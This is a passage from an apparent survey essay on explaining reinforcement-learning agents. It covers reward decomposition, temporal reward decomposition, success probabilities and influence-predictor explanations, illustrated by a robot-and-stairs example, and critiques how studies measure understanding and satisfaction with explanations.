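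An algorithm called HRA calculates the Q-values for each type of reward as if the agent will go on to maximize that type alone. Juozapaitis and colleagues show how this goes wrong in a small grid world with cliffs, a monster, gold and treasure. When the HRA agent is directly below the treasure, it keeps walking into the wall on its right instead of going up to collect the treasure. The bars for moving right include both the treasure and some gold, because the gold bar is calculated as if the agent will fetch the gold next and the treasure bar as if it will go for the treasure. Going up ends the episode with the treasure alone, so moving right always looks better, and the agent never collects either.

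Their own solution, decomposed reward Q-learning, finds the action with the highest total in the next state and uses it to update every component. They prove that this converges to the correct components when the estimates are stored in a table. They also tested a neural-network version in the grid world, where they could calculate the true components. Its bars had almost no error by the end, as did those of decomposed SARSA, while HRA's errors remained large.

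These results complicate the claim in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* that reward bars represent an agent's decisions more faithfully than saliency maps because they are part of the model that makes the decisions. The claim is right in that the agent acts on the sum of the bars. But the paper's agents were trained with HRA, and a bar from such an agent isn't necessarily an accurate forecast of how much of that reward the agent will collect. The paper reports that the driving agent learned about as well as one without the split, but this comparison doesn't test the individual bars.

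But errors are easier to notice in bars than in a total. In a rocket-landing simulator, Juozapaitis and colleagues saw large positive values for types of reward that could only be negative, such as the penalty for high speed. The optimiser had produced small positive values early in training, and later updates amplified them. A single Q-value mixes rewards and penalties, so a positive total would not have looked suspicious. The bars also showed that hints added to speed up learning, such as a reward for moving closer to the landing pad, influenced the agent far more than the penalty for crashing.

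### Splitting the value by time

A Q-value also hides when the agent expects its rewards. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, give the example of a drone that can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. With a discount factor of 0.95, the Q-values are 3.26 for up and 3.52 for down. Their method, *Temporal Reward Decomposition* (TRD), replaces each Q-value with a list of discounted rewards, one for each coming step:

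up: [0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26]

down: [0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81]

Both routes earn 4 points before discounting, but the drone prefers to go down because that route earns them sooner. TRD predicts each of the next N rewards separately and adds one number for all later rewards, so the list sums to the Q-value.

The agent learns the list of expected rewards by comparing it with the next state's list, shifted by one step. The reward it expects three steps from now should match the reward it will expect two steps ahead once it has taken the next step, apart from one step of discounting. The agent therefore updates each entry using the one before it in the next state's list. The exceptions are the first entry, which it updates using the reward it actually receives, and the final entry, which it updates using the last two entries of the next state's list combined. When Towers and colleagues trained only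 the sum of the list, the entries did not converge to the correct values. To look further ahead without a longer list, they let each entry cover several steps, so that six entries of five steps each can cover thirty steps.

Agents that others had already trained on Atari games played about as well after they were retrained with TRD. One scored 399 on Breakout, compared with 387 for the original. Training ran about 10% slower. For Space Invaders, a plot of predicted rewards over the next 40 steps peaks every eight or nine steps, which is roughly how often the agent can hit an alien. The first two peaks are sharp, and later ones spread over several steps as the agent's predictions become less certain. In Seaquest, subtracting the list of predicted rewards for "fire" from the list for "do nothing" gives one negative and one positive spike, followed by almost no difference, because waiting would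 only delay the reward.

For the robot, TRD gives [0, −0.180, 0, 0.583] for up and [0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.590] for down. The onlooker can see that something bad may happen on the second move of the upper route, but not that it is a fall. TRD does distinguish the two buildings that had identical heatmaps, since the list for up would be [0, −0.326, 0, 0.729] if the stairs were replaced by the fixed penalty of 0.362 for leaving A. But an entry doesn't show whether a loss is small and likely or large and unlikely. The −0.180 could be a one-in-five chance of losing 1 or a certain loss of 0.2. Towers and colleagues note that this ambiguity disappears if every reward is either zero or one fixed amount, because the probability can then be calculated from the expected reward.

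*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) divides the Q-value by time step and type of reward at once. For the robot's upper route, this split would show an expected loss of 0.180 from falls on the second move and an expected gain of 0.583 from the goal on the fourth.

### What the displays require

Splitting a Q-value by reward type works only if someone has defined types that mean something to the reader. Chess programs often receive a single reward at the end of the game, so the display would have only one bar, the Q-value itself. The rocket lander has many reward types, but a "de-stabilising angle" bar is more useful to the engineer who wrote the reward function than to a passenger. TRD works without named types, but it doesn't show where a reward comes from.

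Some agents have no Q-values to display. Alabdulkarim and colleagues trained actor-critic agents, which learn a policy and state values instead, so the "Q averages" in their display are presumably averages of state values. With a simulator, one can still calculate a Q-value by taking the action, recording the reward and adding the discounted value of the next state. But an actor-critic agent doesn't choose actions by comparing Q-values, so even a display with one Q-value per action may show a higher value for an action the agent didn't choose.

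Both kinds of split are possible for such agents. Towers and colleagues give a version of TRD for state values, and *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* adds a split by reward type to a broad class of actor-critic algorithms. The second paper is for designers who want to find out why an agent fails to learn.

### Chances of success instead of values

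If Q-values are hard to understand because they have no unit, one remedy is to use a number that people already know. In *Evaluating Human-like Explanations for Robot Actions in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios*, Cruz, Young and colleagues (2022) compared Q-values with the probability of completing the task. They recruited 228 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, and analysed the answers of 183 after excluding those who rushed through the survey.

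Participants saw a robot before and after each of eight actions. The tasks were to cross a square island, look for a table in a simulated building, sort coloured objects with an arm and, in videos of a real humanoid robot, walk to a table. For each action, participants read a question put to the robot and one of two answers, chosen at random. For example, the robot on the island explained its move east by citing either a Q-value of −0.411 or a 65.6% probability of reaching the green goal square. Half of the questions asked why the robot had acted as it did. The other half asked why it had not done something else, and the answers to these gave figures for both actions. Participants rated each answer's usefulness from 0 to 10.

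The table shows the average ratings from the 84 people who scored their own machine-learning expertise at 0 to 2 out of 10, and from the 22 who scored it at 8 or more.

| Group | Q-value, "why" | Q-value, "why not" | Probability, "why" | Probability, "why not" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts | 1.38 | 2.50 | 7.25 | 7.88 |
| Experts | 7.41 | 7.26 | 8.58 | 8.15 |

Across all questions, non-experts rated Q-values 1.94 and probabilities 7.56, while experts rated Q-values 7.33 and probabilities 8.36. Adding the Q-value of the alternative action helped non-experts only a little, which suggests that they need a meaningful scale more than a second number.

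The paper's significance tests compare the ratings with the midpoint of the scale, not with each other. That hardly matters for the non-experts, since a gap of more than five points is far too large to be chance. It matters more for the small differences between "why" and "why not" answers, which also concerned different robot actions. Most of the probability answers name the goal, such as the green square or the table, while the Q-value answers never do, so part of the gain may come from reminding people of the robot's goal. The study measured only how useful people found the answers, not whether they could predict what the robot would do.

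Cruz and colleagues describe three ways to obtain the probability. The first records every episode and counts how often a given action in a given state was part of a successful one. The second learns the probability alongside the Q-value, with a similar update but no discounting. The third calculates it from the Q-value, where R is the total reward for finishing the task:

probability ≈ ½ log₁₀( Q(s,a) / R ) + 1

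The result is then limited to between 0 and 1. With R = 1, this formula turns a Q-value of 0.621 into 89.7%, and the study gave both figures for one of the navigation robot's actions. At least one of the percentages that people preferred to Q-values therefore seems to be a Q-value on a different scale.

The conversion is unreliable because a Q-value falls with distance as well as with danger. For the robot and the stairs, the formula gives 80% for up and 89% for down, but the true chances of reaching the goal are 80% and 100%. The second method would get both right, and "80% against 100%" is probably the clearest numerical answer the onlooker could get.

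But even correct probabilities can contradict the agent's choice, because the agent maximises discounted reward rather than its chance of success. If the chance of a fall were 5%, going up would be worth 0.648 and the robot would take the upper route. An explanation of why it did not go down would then give a 95% chance of success for the upper route and 100% for the lower one.

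## Experiential explanations and the models behind them

Someone who hears "80% against 100%" still doesn't know what goes wrong in the other 20% of cases. Alabdulkarim and colleagues address this with an *experiential explanation*, a sentence that contrasts the agent's route with the person's alternative in terms of the sources of reward that influence each. In their stairs example, the explanation is "If I go up, I fear falling down the stairs; going down feels safer." The agent's value estimates can't supply this contrast because they merge the goal and the stairs into one number, so the method trains extra models alongside the agent to keep the two separate.

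### One predictor for each source of reward

Each extra model is an *influence predictor*, which estimates how strongly one source of reward bears on each state and action. The robot would have two, one for the goal and one for the stairs. Training works as follows:

1. The agent learns in the usual way, and the program records each state, action, reward and next state.
2. The program copies every record into a separate memory for each predictor.
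3. In each copy, it keeps the reward only if it came from that predictor's source, and removes any minus sign. Every other reward becomes zero.
4. Each predictor learns from its own memory, while the agent learns from the original records.

The predictors never choose an action, so the agent learns what it would have learned without them. Alabdulkarim and colleagues see this as an advantage over agents built from separate parts, because making the agent easier to explain doesn't make it perform worse.

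The rule that the predictors learn is a modified Bellman equation, the equation behind Q-learning:

U_c(s,a) = |r_c| + γ max U_c(s′,a′)

U_c is the influence of source c, and r_c is the reward from that source on the latest step. Unlike in ordinary Q-learning, only one source counts, and a penalty counts as if it were a reward.

The second change makes a predictor for the stairs useful. The "max" picks the best available action, and if falls counted as losses, the best action would be to stay away from the stairs. The estimate would then be −0.2 at A, which the robot can't leave without risking a fall, and zero everywhere else. Without the minus sign, the "best" action is to fall, so the estimate is highest beside the stairs and decreases with distance.

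Strictly, the influence formula measures how soon and how reliably the agent could get a particular reward if it tried to. In an earlier version of the paper, Alabdulkarim and colleagues instead interpret a high influence as meaning that the agent is more likely to encounter that reward later.

### From influences to a sentence

The onlooker asks a why-not question by naming an action, a series of actions or a whole route. A simulator plays out the agent's own route to the end of the episode. It then goes back, forces the agent to do what the onlooker suggested, and lets the agent's policy choose the actions after that. At every state on both routes, the program looks up each predictor's highest influence value for any action.

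The simpler version of the method is the *aggregated* form, which averages these influences over each route:

mean influence of c = Σ max U_c(s,a) / number of states

The program assigns each source of reward to the route on which its mean is higher and drops any source whose means are similar. The designer supplies the wording by extending the reward function to return a phrase with each number, such as "fall down stairs" with −1. The program then inserts the phrase into a template.

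The grid-world experiment used two templates. If a danger has more influence on the onlooker's route, the explanation ends with the claim that the agent's direction is safer. If the goal has less influence on that route, it ends with the claim that the agent's direction is better. In the earlier version of the paper, the method checks for danger first and then for the goal. If neither template fits, it compares the cost of the two routes and then their final rewards. In the journal version, one explanation can mention several sources.

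### The stairs, worked through

Alabdulkarim and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99 for their grid-world agent but only 0.5 for its predictors. This makes influence very local, since it halves with every extra move. The table shows the influences for the robot and the stairs with the 0.5 discount, and leaves out S because both routes start there.

| Influence | A | B | C | Mean, up | D1 | D2 | D3 | D4 | D5 | Mean, down |
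|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stairs | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.583 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.063 | 0.031 | 0.016 | 0.097 |
| Goal | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.567 | 0.063 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.388 |

At A the robot could step straight onto the stairs, so their influence is 1. That influence halves with each move the robot would need to get back to A, which is one move from B and two from D1. The goal's influence is 1 at C and D5 and halves with each move back, except at A, where the risk of a fall lowers it to 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2.

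The mean influence of the stairs is six times as high on the upper route, so the danger template applies:

"If the robot goes up, it will pass through regions influenced by the stairs; going down feels safer."

That is a good answer to the onlooker. It names the stairs, and the robot would indeed go up if someone removed them.

The goal also has more influence on the upper route, which favours going up. The sentence omits this because neither template covers a source of reward that favours the onlooker's choice. Subtracting the stairs' influence from the goal's gives −0.017 for up and 0.291 for down, so the two together favour going down. But the onlooker never learns that the robot gave up a shorter route to avoid the danger.

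Averaging causes less trouble here than it did for the "Q averages". With a 0.1 chance of a fall, the Q averages contradicted the robot's choice, but the stairs still have a mean influence of 0.583 on the upper route and 0.097 on the lower one, so the sentence stays the same. It also stays the same if the simulated robot happens to fall at A. (The earlier version of the paper also helps with the odd scale of those Q averages. Reaching the goal gave a reward of up to 10 there, so the averages near 10 in the journal version are probably left over from it.)

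On any safe route of more than a few cells, the goal influences add up to almost 2, so averaging them gives roughly 2 divided by the number of cells. "Less influenced by the goal" therefore mostly means that the route is longer.

### The local form

An average over a whole episode would be less informative in Crafter, the game modelled on Minecraft, where the agent has to complete a long series of tasks. Alabdulkarim and colleagues rewarded the agent for steps towards digging up a diamond and penalised it for making swords or killing zombies. They trained 15 predictors: ten for useful achievements such as collecting wood or building a table, four for penalised achievements, and one for health.

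The influence of each achievement rises until the agent completes it, then drops sharply. A graph of all the influences over one game therefore shows the order in which the agent pursues its subgoals. A value heatmap could not show this order because it has only one colour per position.

The *local* form of the explanation uses only a short segment of each route, made up of the action in question and the next five steps. The program finds the predictor with the highest influence in each state of a segment, which gives one set of strongest influences for the agent's choice and one for the alternative. If the sets are identical, the program ranks the predictors by their mean influence over each segment and takes the top three for each option.

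In one example, an agent named Jade collects wood from a sparse forest. The explanation says this led Jade to prioritise building a table, building a stone pickaxe and getting stones next. It adds that in the dense forest Jade would have had to think about owning a wooden pickaxe, fearing for its health and avoiding dangerous zombies.

This is much more informative than two numbers would be, but it depends heavily on the designer's wording. The zombie predictor tracks the penalty that Jade receives for *killing* a zombie. "Avoiding dangerous zombies" suggests that the zombies would hurt Jade, which the health predictor covers. A reader might draw quite different conclusions from the more literal phrase "avoiding the temptation to kill zombies".

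The list for the dense forest also mixes an attraction, the pickaxe, with a danger. Most of the predictors don't distinguish positive rewards from negative ones, so the reader has to tell from the words which is which. For the robot, the local form would show the stairs and the goal as the strongest influences on both routes. Ranking them by their means would put the stairs first for up and the goal first for down. The explanations for the two routes would therefore differ only in order, and the onlooker might not realise that the order matters.

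The diamond is worth 50, while every other achievement is worth between −1 and 1, so the diamond would probably dominate most explanations if the influences were compared directly. Alabdulkarim and colleagues therefore put all the influences on a common scale first. As a result, the top three influences are not necessarily the ones that contribute most to the agent's value estimate, and may just be unusually strong at that moment. The researchers also leave open how the influences interact, such as whether one achievement matters only because it makes another possible.

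### Why the influences don't add up to the Q-value

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) classifies experiential explanations as a form of reward decomposition. Both methods separate the sources of reward. But in a correct decomposition, every part describes what the agent will do, and the parts add up to the Q-value. Each grid-world influence predictor instead describes the best route to its own reward, even when that reward is a penalty.

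The table compares the two methods for the robot's choice at S, using the agent's discount of 0.9 for both so that the numbers are comparable.

| | Up | Down |
|---|---|---|
| Goal part of the Q-value | 0.583 | 0.590 |
| Fall part of the Q-value | −0.180 | 0 |
| Sum of the parts (the Q-value) | 0.403 | 0.590 |
| Influence of the goal | 0.583 | 0.590 |
| Influence of the stairs | 0.900 | 0.729 |
| Goal influence minus stair influence | −0.317 | −0.139 |

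The two methods agree on the goal but differ on the stairs, especially for the lower route. The fall part there is zero because a robot that takes the lower route never falls. The influence is 0.729 because the robot *could* go to D1, turn round, walk back through S to A and fall down the stairs.

This resembles the flaw that Juozapaitis and colleagues found in HRA, which also treats each type of reward as if it were the only one and so generally overestimates Q-values. Influence predictors err in the other direction for penalties, because they describe an agent that seeks the penalty out, while a penalty part in HRA describes one that does all it can to avoid it.

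The same flaw does much more harm when the agent acts on the sum. In *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Russell and Zimdars (2003) studied agents made of several subagents, each with its own reward. The agent chose the action with the highest total Q-value. Its behaviour was suboptimal if each subagent ran its own Q-learning, but SARSA avoided the problem. An agent never uses influence predictors to choose its actions, so the flaw can spoil only the explanation.

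Suppose the robot can walk past the stairs without any risk, and falls only if it deliberately steps onto them. The influence of the stairs is the same as before, because it doesn't depend on the chance of an accidental fall. Suppose also that the upper route is now eight moves long instead of four. The robot goes down because that way is shorter, and would do so even if there were no stairs. But the mean influence of the stairs is 0.283 on the upper route and 0.097 on the lower one, so the explanation is still that going down feels safer. The earlier version of the method would give only that explanation. The journal version would add that the upper route is less influenced by the goal, which is the real reason, but would still mention the stairs.

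A wrong reason of this kind is hard to spot because it sounds sensible. The method works best when an agent that is close to a danger is also likely to be harmed by it.

### Do the predictors match the agent?

Alabdulkarim and colleagues tested faithfulness by checking how well the predictors could reproduce the agent's decisions. For each action, they added up the influences of the positive sources, subtracted those of the negative ones, and picked the action with the highest total:

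predicted action = argmax [ Σ positive U(s,a) − Σ negative U(s,a) ]

With a discount of 0.5, the robot's totals at S are 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4 for up and 0.031 − 0.125 = −0.094 for down, so the rule correctly predicts down. It also predicts the right move in the other eight cells. But if the robot can walk past the stairs without risk and the upper route has its usual four moves, the rule still predicts down, while the robot goes up.

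In the actual grid world, the rule matched the agent's action 72% of the time. A classifier trained to predict the agent's action from the influences matched it 76% of the time. In states where an influence exceeded 0.1, which covered at least 20% of the environment, the rule matched 83% of the time, and agreement passed 90% at higher thresholds. The goal predictor alone matched every action in states where its influence was at least 0.2.

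They argue that the predictors are therefore most faithful where decisions matter most. The agent visits those places more often during training, which gives both the agent and the predictors more practice. This is plausible, but the places with strong influence also include some of the easiest decisions. With a discount of 0.5, a reward of 1 has an influence of 0.2 or more only within the last three moves before the agent collects it, and almost any competent agent that close to the goal will walk straight to it. Agreement at places like S, where the agent would go one way to reach the goal and the other to avoid the danger, would be more informative, but the paper doesn't report it separately.

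In Crafter, the simple rule matched the agent's action 73.35% of the time. The classifier was right 69.61% of the time when choosing among the four movements, and 60.71% when choosing among all 11 actions. Alabdulkarim and colleagues compare the last figure with the 9% expected from random guessing. Always guessing the agent's most common action would be a tougher comparison, especially since they say training covered some paths far more than others.

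The most impressive result concerns state values. They added up the Crafter predictors' values at each state, counting the penalised achievements as negative, and compared the total with the agent's own estimate. Over nine runs from different starting points, the error averaged 3.13% and never exceeded 3.82% in any run. (The measure squares the percentage error at each state, averages the squares and takes the root, so large errors count for more.)

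This close match is compatible with the argument that influences don't add up, because the Crafter predictors learned differently from the grid-world ones. The grid-world predictors were deep Q-networks, which use the "max" in the formula. The Crafter predictors used PPO with the same settings as the agent, including its discount factor of 0.95. PPO bases its value estimates on the rewards that follow the agent's actual moves. A Crafter predictor therefore estimates roughly how much of the predictor's reward the agent will collect, much like one part of a reward decomposition. If every predictor learned perfectly and together they covered all the rewards, their values would add up to the agent's.

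The 3.13% is therefore good evidence that training worked, but weaker evidence that each predictor is right. An overestimate for wood and an underestimate for stone would cancel out. The diamond is worth at least 50 times as much as anything else, so late in the game a good diamond predictor could produce most of the total. All nine runs used the same agent on the same map, so they provide little evidence of how well the method would work elsewhere.

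A matching total also doesn't guarantee that the program mentions the right influences. These tests all check the predictors, not the sentences. Researchers could test the sentences directly by finding one that gives the blue squares as the reason for the agent's route, removing those squares from the room and checking whether the route changes. People who read the sentences predicted the agent's behaviour better than people who got no explanation, but this doesn't show that the sentences are faithful, since an unfaithful explanation can also help people predict.

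### What the method needs

Experiential explanations, like reward decomposition, first require labelled sources of reward that mean something to the audience. How the designer groups the rewards limits how specific an explanation can be. If one predictor covers every staircase, the explanation can't identify which one the robot is avoiding.

The method also needs access to the agent while it trains. Alabdulkarim and colleagues expect it to work with any learning algorithm whose transitions they can observe, and they used it with two kinds of predictor. Someone who buys a finished robot could record new transitions by letting it run, but a well-trained robot seldom falls down stairs, so a new stairs predictor would have few falls to learn from. Each additional source of reward also requires training another network.

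Even with full access, the predictors learn only from places the agent visited. A why-not question is about a route the agent did not take, and often one it learned to avoid early in training. The predictors may therefore be least reliable on the part of the map that the onlooker is asking about.

Finally, the method needs a simulator, or a learned model of the environment, that predicts the results of actions accurately enough to play out both routes. Either is easy to get for a grid world or a video game but much harder for a robot in someone's home. Alabdulkarim and colleagues leave robotics to future work.

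Singh and colleagues, from the same research group, use agents that learn such a model anyway. Their agent is based on DreamerV3, which learns a model that predicts the next state from the current state and action, and trains its policy on experience simulated with that model. The same model can simulate what would follow from an action a person suggests.

They use it to produce a different kind of explanation. Besides the usual model, they train a *reverse world model* on the same experience in reverse order and without the rewards. It takes the state that the person's action would lead to and predicts what the world should have looked like beforehand for the agent to choose that action. For the robot, the result might be a picture of the upper corridor with no stairs beside it, from which the onlooker could see what to change. The prediction may be wrong, but the onlooker can test it by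 blocking off the stairs and seeing whether the robot goes up.

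## How understanding, completeness and satisfaction are measured

Researchers who compare explanation formats need to know whether people understood an explanation, as well as whether it is true of the agent. To measure understanding, they either give people a task that requires some understanding of the agent or ask them to rate the explanation in a questionnaire. Many papers call the tasks objective measures and the ratings subjective ones, but the terms vary. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls a measure objective only if it needs no human feedback, such as an agent's total reward. The survey also finds no consensus on how to measure explainability.

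### Predicting what the agent will do

In a *prediction task*, people who have seen explanations guess what the agent will do next. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the task is easy to score and works in almost any environment. But people can guess correctly without understanding the agent. The robot has only two moves at S, so a random guess is right half the time. Someone who wrongly thinks the robot prefers wide corridors will also correctly predict "down" if the lower corridor is wider.

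The task also suits some explanations better than others. An explanation that mentions the next action reveals the answer, so researchers have to leave the action out even if people would find it useful. In a game with thousands of moves, someone could read hundreds of explanations of single actions without grasping the agent's strategy.

In *Metrics for Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) advise researchers to ask people how confident they are in each prediction and why they made it. The reasons would reveal the wide-corridor theory, but someone has to read and classify them all.

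Gyevnar and Towers propose a harder version, in which people pick a change to the environment that would make the agent act differently. An onlooker who picks "remove the stairs" rather than "widen the upper corridor" has probably understood the robot's choice. This test doesn't suit explanations that already show such a change, like the picture of a corridor without stairs that a reverse world model might produce.

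### Goals, reasons and descriptions

In another task, people identify the agent's goal. Researchers train several agents on different reward functions, then show people one agent and a list of possible goals. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) compares explanations in this way. The task covers more of the agent's behaviour than a single move does, but it needs situations in which the possible goals lead to different actions. Suppose one robot weighs the risk of the stairs against the length of the route, and another avoids stairs however long the route is. Both move down at S, and they act differently only where the risk of a fall is low enough for the first robot to accept. An explanation that names the agent's rewards, as an experiential explanation does, may also reveal much of the answer.

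Gyevnar and Towers also suggest asking about the agent's sub-goals, meaning what it is trying to do over the next few moves. They know of no objective way to establish an agent's true sub-goal, so researchers may have to label the situations by hand.

Researchers can also ask people to rank the factors behind a choice by importance. This tests whether people know the agent's reasons, but the researchers need a correct order to mark against, and there may be more than one. For the robot's move down, ranking the parts of the Q-value by size puts the goal first, since the fall part is zero, but ranking them by how much they differ between the two routes puts falls first. Someone who understood why the robot didn't go up would put falls first, and would lose marks if the researchers had ranked by size.

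In a more open task, people describe the agent in their own words. Researchers mark the description against a rubric, a list of points that a good answer should contain. Hoffman and colleagues show how to make one by breaking up an expert's explanation. Their example, an explanation of a car's cruise control, contains ten concepts, seven relations and six propositions. The percentage of these that appear in a person's description suggests how complete their understanding is.

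Descriptions can reveal misunderstandings that nobody thought to test for. But people may understand more than they write down, or copy a phrase such as "going down feels safer" without fully understanding it. Hoffman and colleagues also cite evidence that explaining something improves one's own understanding of it, so a description task may raise scores on any test that follows.

For people who work alongside an agent, Gyevnar and Towers propose measuring how well the team does its job and how often its members get in each other's way. The chess puzzles that Puri and colleagues used are a test of this kind. But success may not come from the explanation. Hoffman and colleagues cite research in which people ran a simulated industrial process well with a limited or even incorrect understanding of it, so they recommend using more than one measure of understanding. Response time is easy to add,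 but it is very noisy.

### The satisfaction scale

Hoffman and colleagues define *explanation satisfaction* as the degree to which people feel they understand the system. Their questionnaire has eight statements, which people rate from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). In shortened form, they are:

1. I understand how the system works from the explanation.
2. The explanation is satisfying.
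3. It has enough detail.
4. It seems complete.
5. It tells me how to use the system.
6. It is useful to my goals.
7. It shows me how accurate the system is.
8. It lets me judge when to trust the system and when not to.

These statements suit explanations of the whole system better than explanations of one decision. The sentence about the stairs may answer the onlooker's question perfectly, yet it doesn't show how accurate the robot is or how to use it. A low total could therefore mean that the sentence was bad or that half of the statements didn't apply to it. Researchers comparing formats can learn more from the separate ratings than from the total.

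The last statement is about whether the explanation helps people decide when to trust the system. To measure how much people trust it, Hoffman and colleagues offer a separate scale for those who have used the system for a while. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) argues that an explanation should increase trust only where the trust is justified, so a higher trust score isn't always better. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) likewise uses the eight satisfaction statements alongside a different questionnaire for trust and distrust.

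The evidence for the satisfaction scale is weaker than its frequent use suggests. Hoffman and colleagues began with nine statements and asked 35 people at a meeting of explainable-AI researchers whether each was essential, useful or unnecessary for measuring satisfaction. They dropped one statement, about irrelevant details, that many people found confusing. On a scale from −1 to 1, average agreement ranged from 0.43 to 0.60 across professional groups, while the guideline they cite sets a minimum of 0.50. They also counted "useful" votes along with "essential" ones, which makes a high score easier to get.

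The reported Cronbach's alpha of 0.86 means that answers to the different statements were consistent with one another. But this figure comes before the part of the study in which people rated explanations, so it presumably describes the researchers' votes on the statements.

Only eight volunteers, all students and junior researchers at Hoffman's institute, then used the scale to rate explanations of everyday technology such as cruise control. Experts had written good explanations, and the study's researchers had written bad ones with too little information, irrelevant details and some errors. The good explanations averaged 42.75 and the bad ones 30.00. The difference was large but narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p < .08).

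The printed numbers also contain mistakes. Eight ratings of at most 5 can't add up to 42.75, so the volunteers may have used the nine-statement draft. The reported test statistic of .455 doesn't match the p-value either, though 4.55 would.

Hoffman and colleagues did not test whether people who gave higher ratings had understood more. The journal version, *Measures for explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2023), again treats satisfaction and people's understanding of the system as separate things to measure.

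### Rated completeness and coverage

The fourth statement measures *rated completeness*, which is how complete people say an explanation is. *Coverage* is the extent to which an explanation includes what drives the decision. As with faithfulness, people can't judge coverage just by reading the explanation. Hoffman's (2019) slides on explainable AI similarly list completeness as a property of the explanation and put users' judgments in a separate list.

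Kulesza and colleagues (2015) advise designers to make explanations sound and complete without overwhelming people. They call an explanation sound if everything in it is true of the system, and complete if it covers much of the system. Completeness can conflict with not overwhelming people, because each added fact gives them more to take in.

Four facts settle the robot's choice at S: both routes lead to a reward, the upper one is shorter, it carries a risk of a costly fall, and later rewards count for less. Suppose the onlooker gets one of these explanations:

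- "The robot compared both routes all the way to the goal and chose the one with the higher expected reward."
- A page with the floor plan, every reward, the 0.2 chance of a fall, the discount factor and the formula for the total.

The sentence is correct and seems thorough, so people might well rate it as complete. But it leaves out the stairs, the lengths of the routes and the discounting, and would be equally true in any other building. The page contains everything needed to calculate the robot's choice, but someone who can't do the calculation might call it incomplete because it has no explanation in words of why the robot went down.

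Coverage also depends on the counting method. The explanation "It went down because of the stairs" contains one of the four facts, or 25%. But falls account for 96% of the difference between the two Q-values, which is the more relevant percentage for a why-not question.

Experts can also miss what an explanation leaves out. Hoffman and colleagues provide a checklist of yes-or-no questions for independent researchers, such as whether an explanation is sufficiently complete. *XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality* (2024) describes the satisfaction scale as the user-centred variant of this checklist. An expert who hasn't examined the agent can notice that an explanation is vague, but can't tell that it omits a relevant detail such as the stairs.

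### Explanations that only sound like reasons

If satisfaction reflects understanding, people should give low ratings to *placebic* explanations, which contain no usable information. Two studies by the same team compared these with *actionable* explanations, which give people new information they can use in later decisions.

*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) had participants solve chess puzzles. During practice, a program recommended a move after each mistake. One group got no explanation for the move, another got placebic explanations such as "This move is the most advantageous," and a third was told, for example, that the move would attack the king and a rook at once. Participants then solved up to five more puzzles without help. In total, 108 participants, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, began the practice section, and the test results cover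 70 of them.

In *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), participants chose the age at which people in invented scenarios should start claiming US Social Security payments to get the most money over their lifetimes. The placebic explanation was that the best age produces the most benefits. The actionable explanation was that a person with a long lifespan should file later because this increases the monthly payments. The study recruited 189 people through the website Prolific and split them into three groups of 63. They made decisions for ten practice scenarios and then ten test scenarios.

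The studies use the same design and the same three categories of survey question, but different data. Their tasks and recruitment sites differ, and the Social Security study cites the chess study as earlier work. The table shows average results in the test sections.

| Explanations during practice | Chess score (higher is better) | Social Security error in years (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.110 | 2.87 |
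| Placebic | 0.102 | 3.05 |
| Actionable | 0.129 | 2.52 |

The chess score combines speed and accuracy. Solving a puzzle in two moves and 30 seconds gives 0.129, while taking 48 seconds gives 0.102. In both studies, the actionable group did significantly better than the placebic group, but it did significantly better than the group without explanations only in the bonus payments people earned for accuracy in the Social Security task.

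The ratings did not show the same advantage. In the chess study, the groups did not differ significantly in their satisfaction with the practice section or the program, or in how helpful they found the explanations. Shymanski and colleagues say this supports their prediction that placebic and actionable explanations satisfy people equally. But with about 30 people per group, the study could easily have missed a real difference. The ratings also came from 96 people, at least 26 of whom were not included in the test results. The researchers had removed 44% of the test attempts because people did not finish, took too long or made too many mistakes.

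The Social Security study dealt with the first problem by testing whether the two groups' ratings were close enough to count as equal. Satisfaction with the program was equal to within half a point on a seven-point scale, though this result was barely significant (p = .048). For satisfaction with the practice section and for how helpful people found the explanations, the results showed neither a difference nor equality.

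Two of the three statements about satisfaction with the program were about enjoyment. People can enjoy a program without learning from it, so it isn't surprising that these ratings had almost no relationship with test errors (r = −0.07). Ratings of whether the explanations helped were moderately correlated with test errors (r = −0.32), and people who made smaller errors tended to give higher ratings. But participants saw their error and bonus after every test scenario, before they filled in the survey, so they may simply have given the explanations credit for a good score.

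Neither study used a reinforcement-learning agent or the full scale by Hoffman and colleagues, and researchers wrote all the explanations by hand. The studies therefore don't show which format works best. However, people in them could be as satisfied with an empty explanation as with a useful one, so satisfaction shouldn't be treated as evidence of understanding.

The timing of a question can also affect the answer. Shymanski and colleagues cite an experiment by Chromik and colleagues in which people rated their own understanding lower after being tested on it. Ratings collected before a test may therefore be too high.

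### Why researchers still need ratings

Gyevnar and Towers criticise researchers who call an explanation successful because people rated it highly, but they want to keep the ratings. People may not use an explanation they dislike, even if it works well in an experiment that pays them to read it. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that the most direct test of a system with explanations may be how easily people adopt it. They quote an account of early medical programs whose developers found that doctors would not accept a diagnosis on faith, which led to the first systems with explanations. They also acknowledge that shallow explanations will satisfy many people and lead them to adopt a system, so adoption has the same weakness as satisfaction as a measure.

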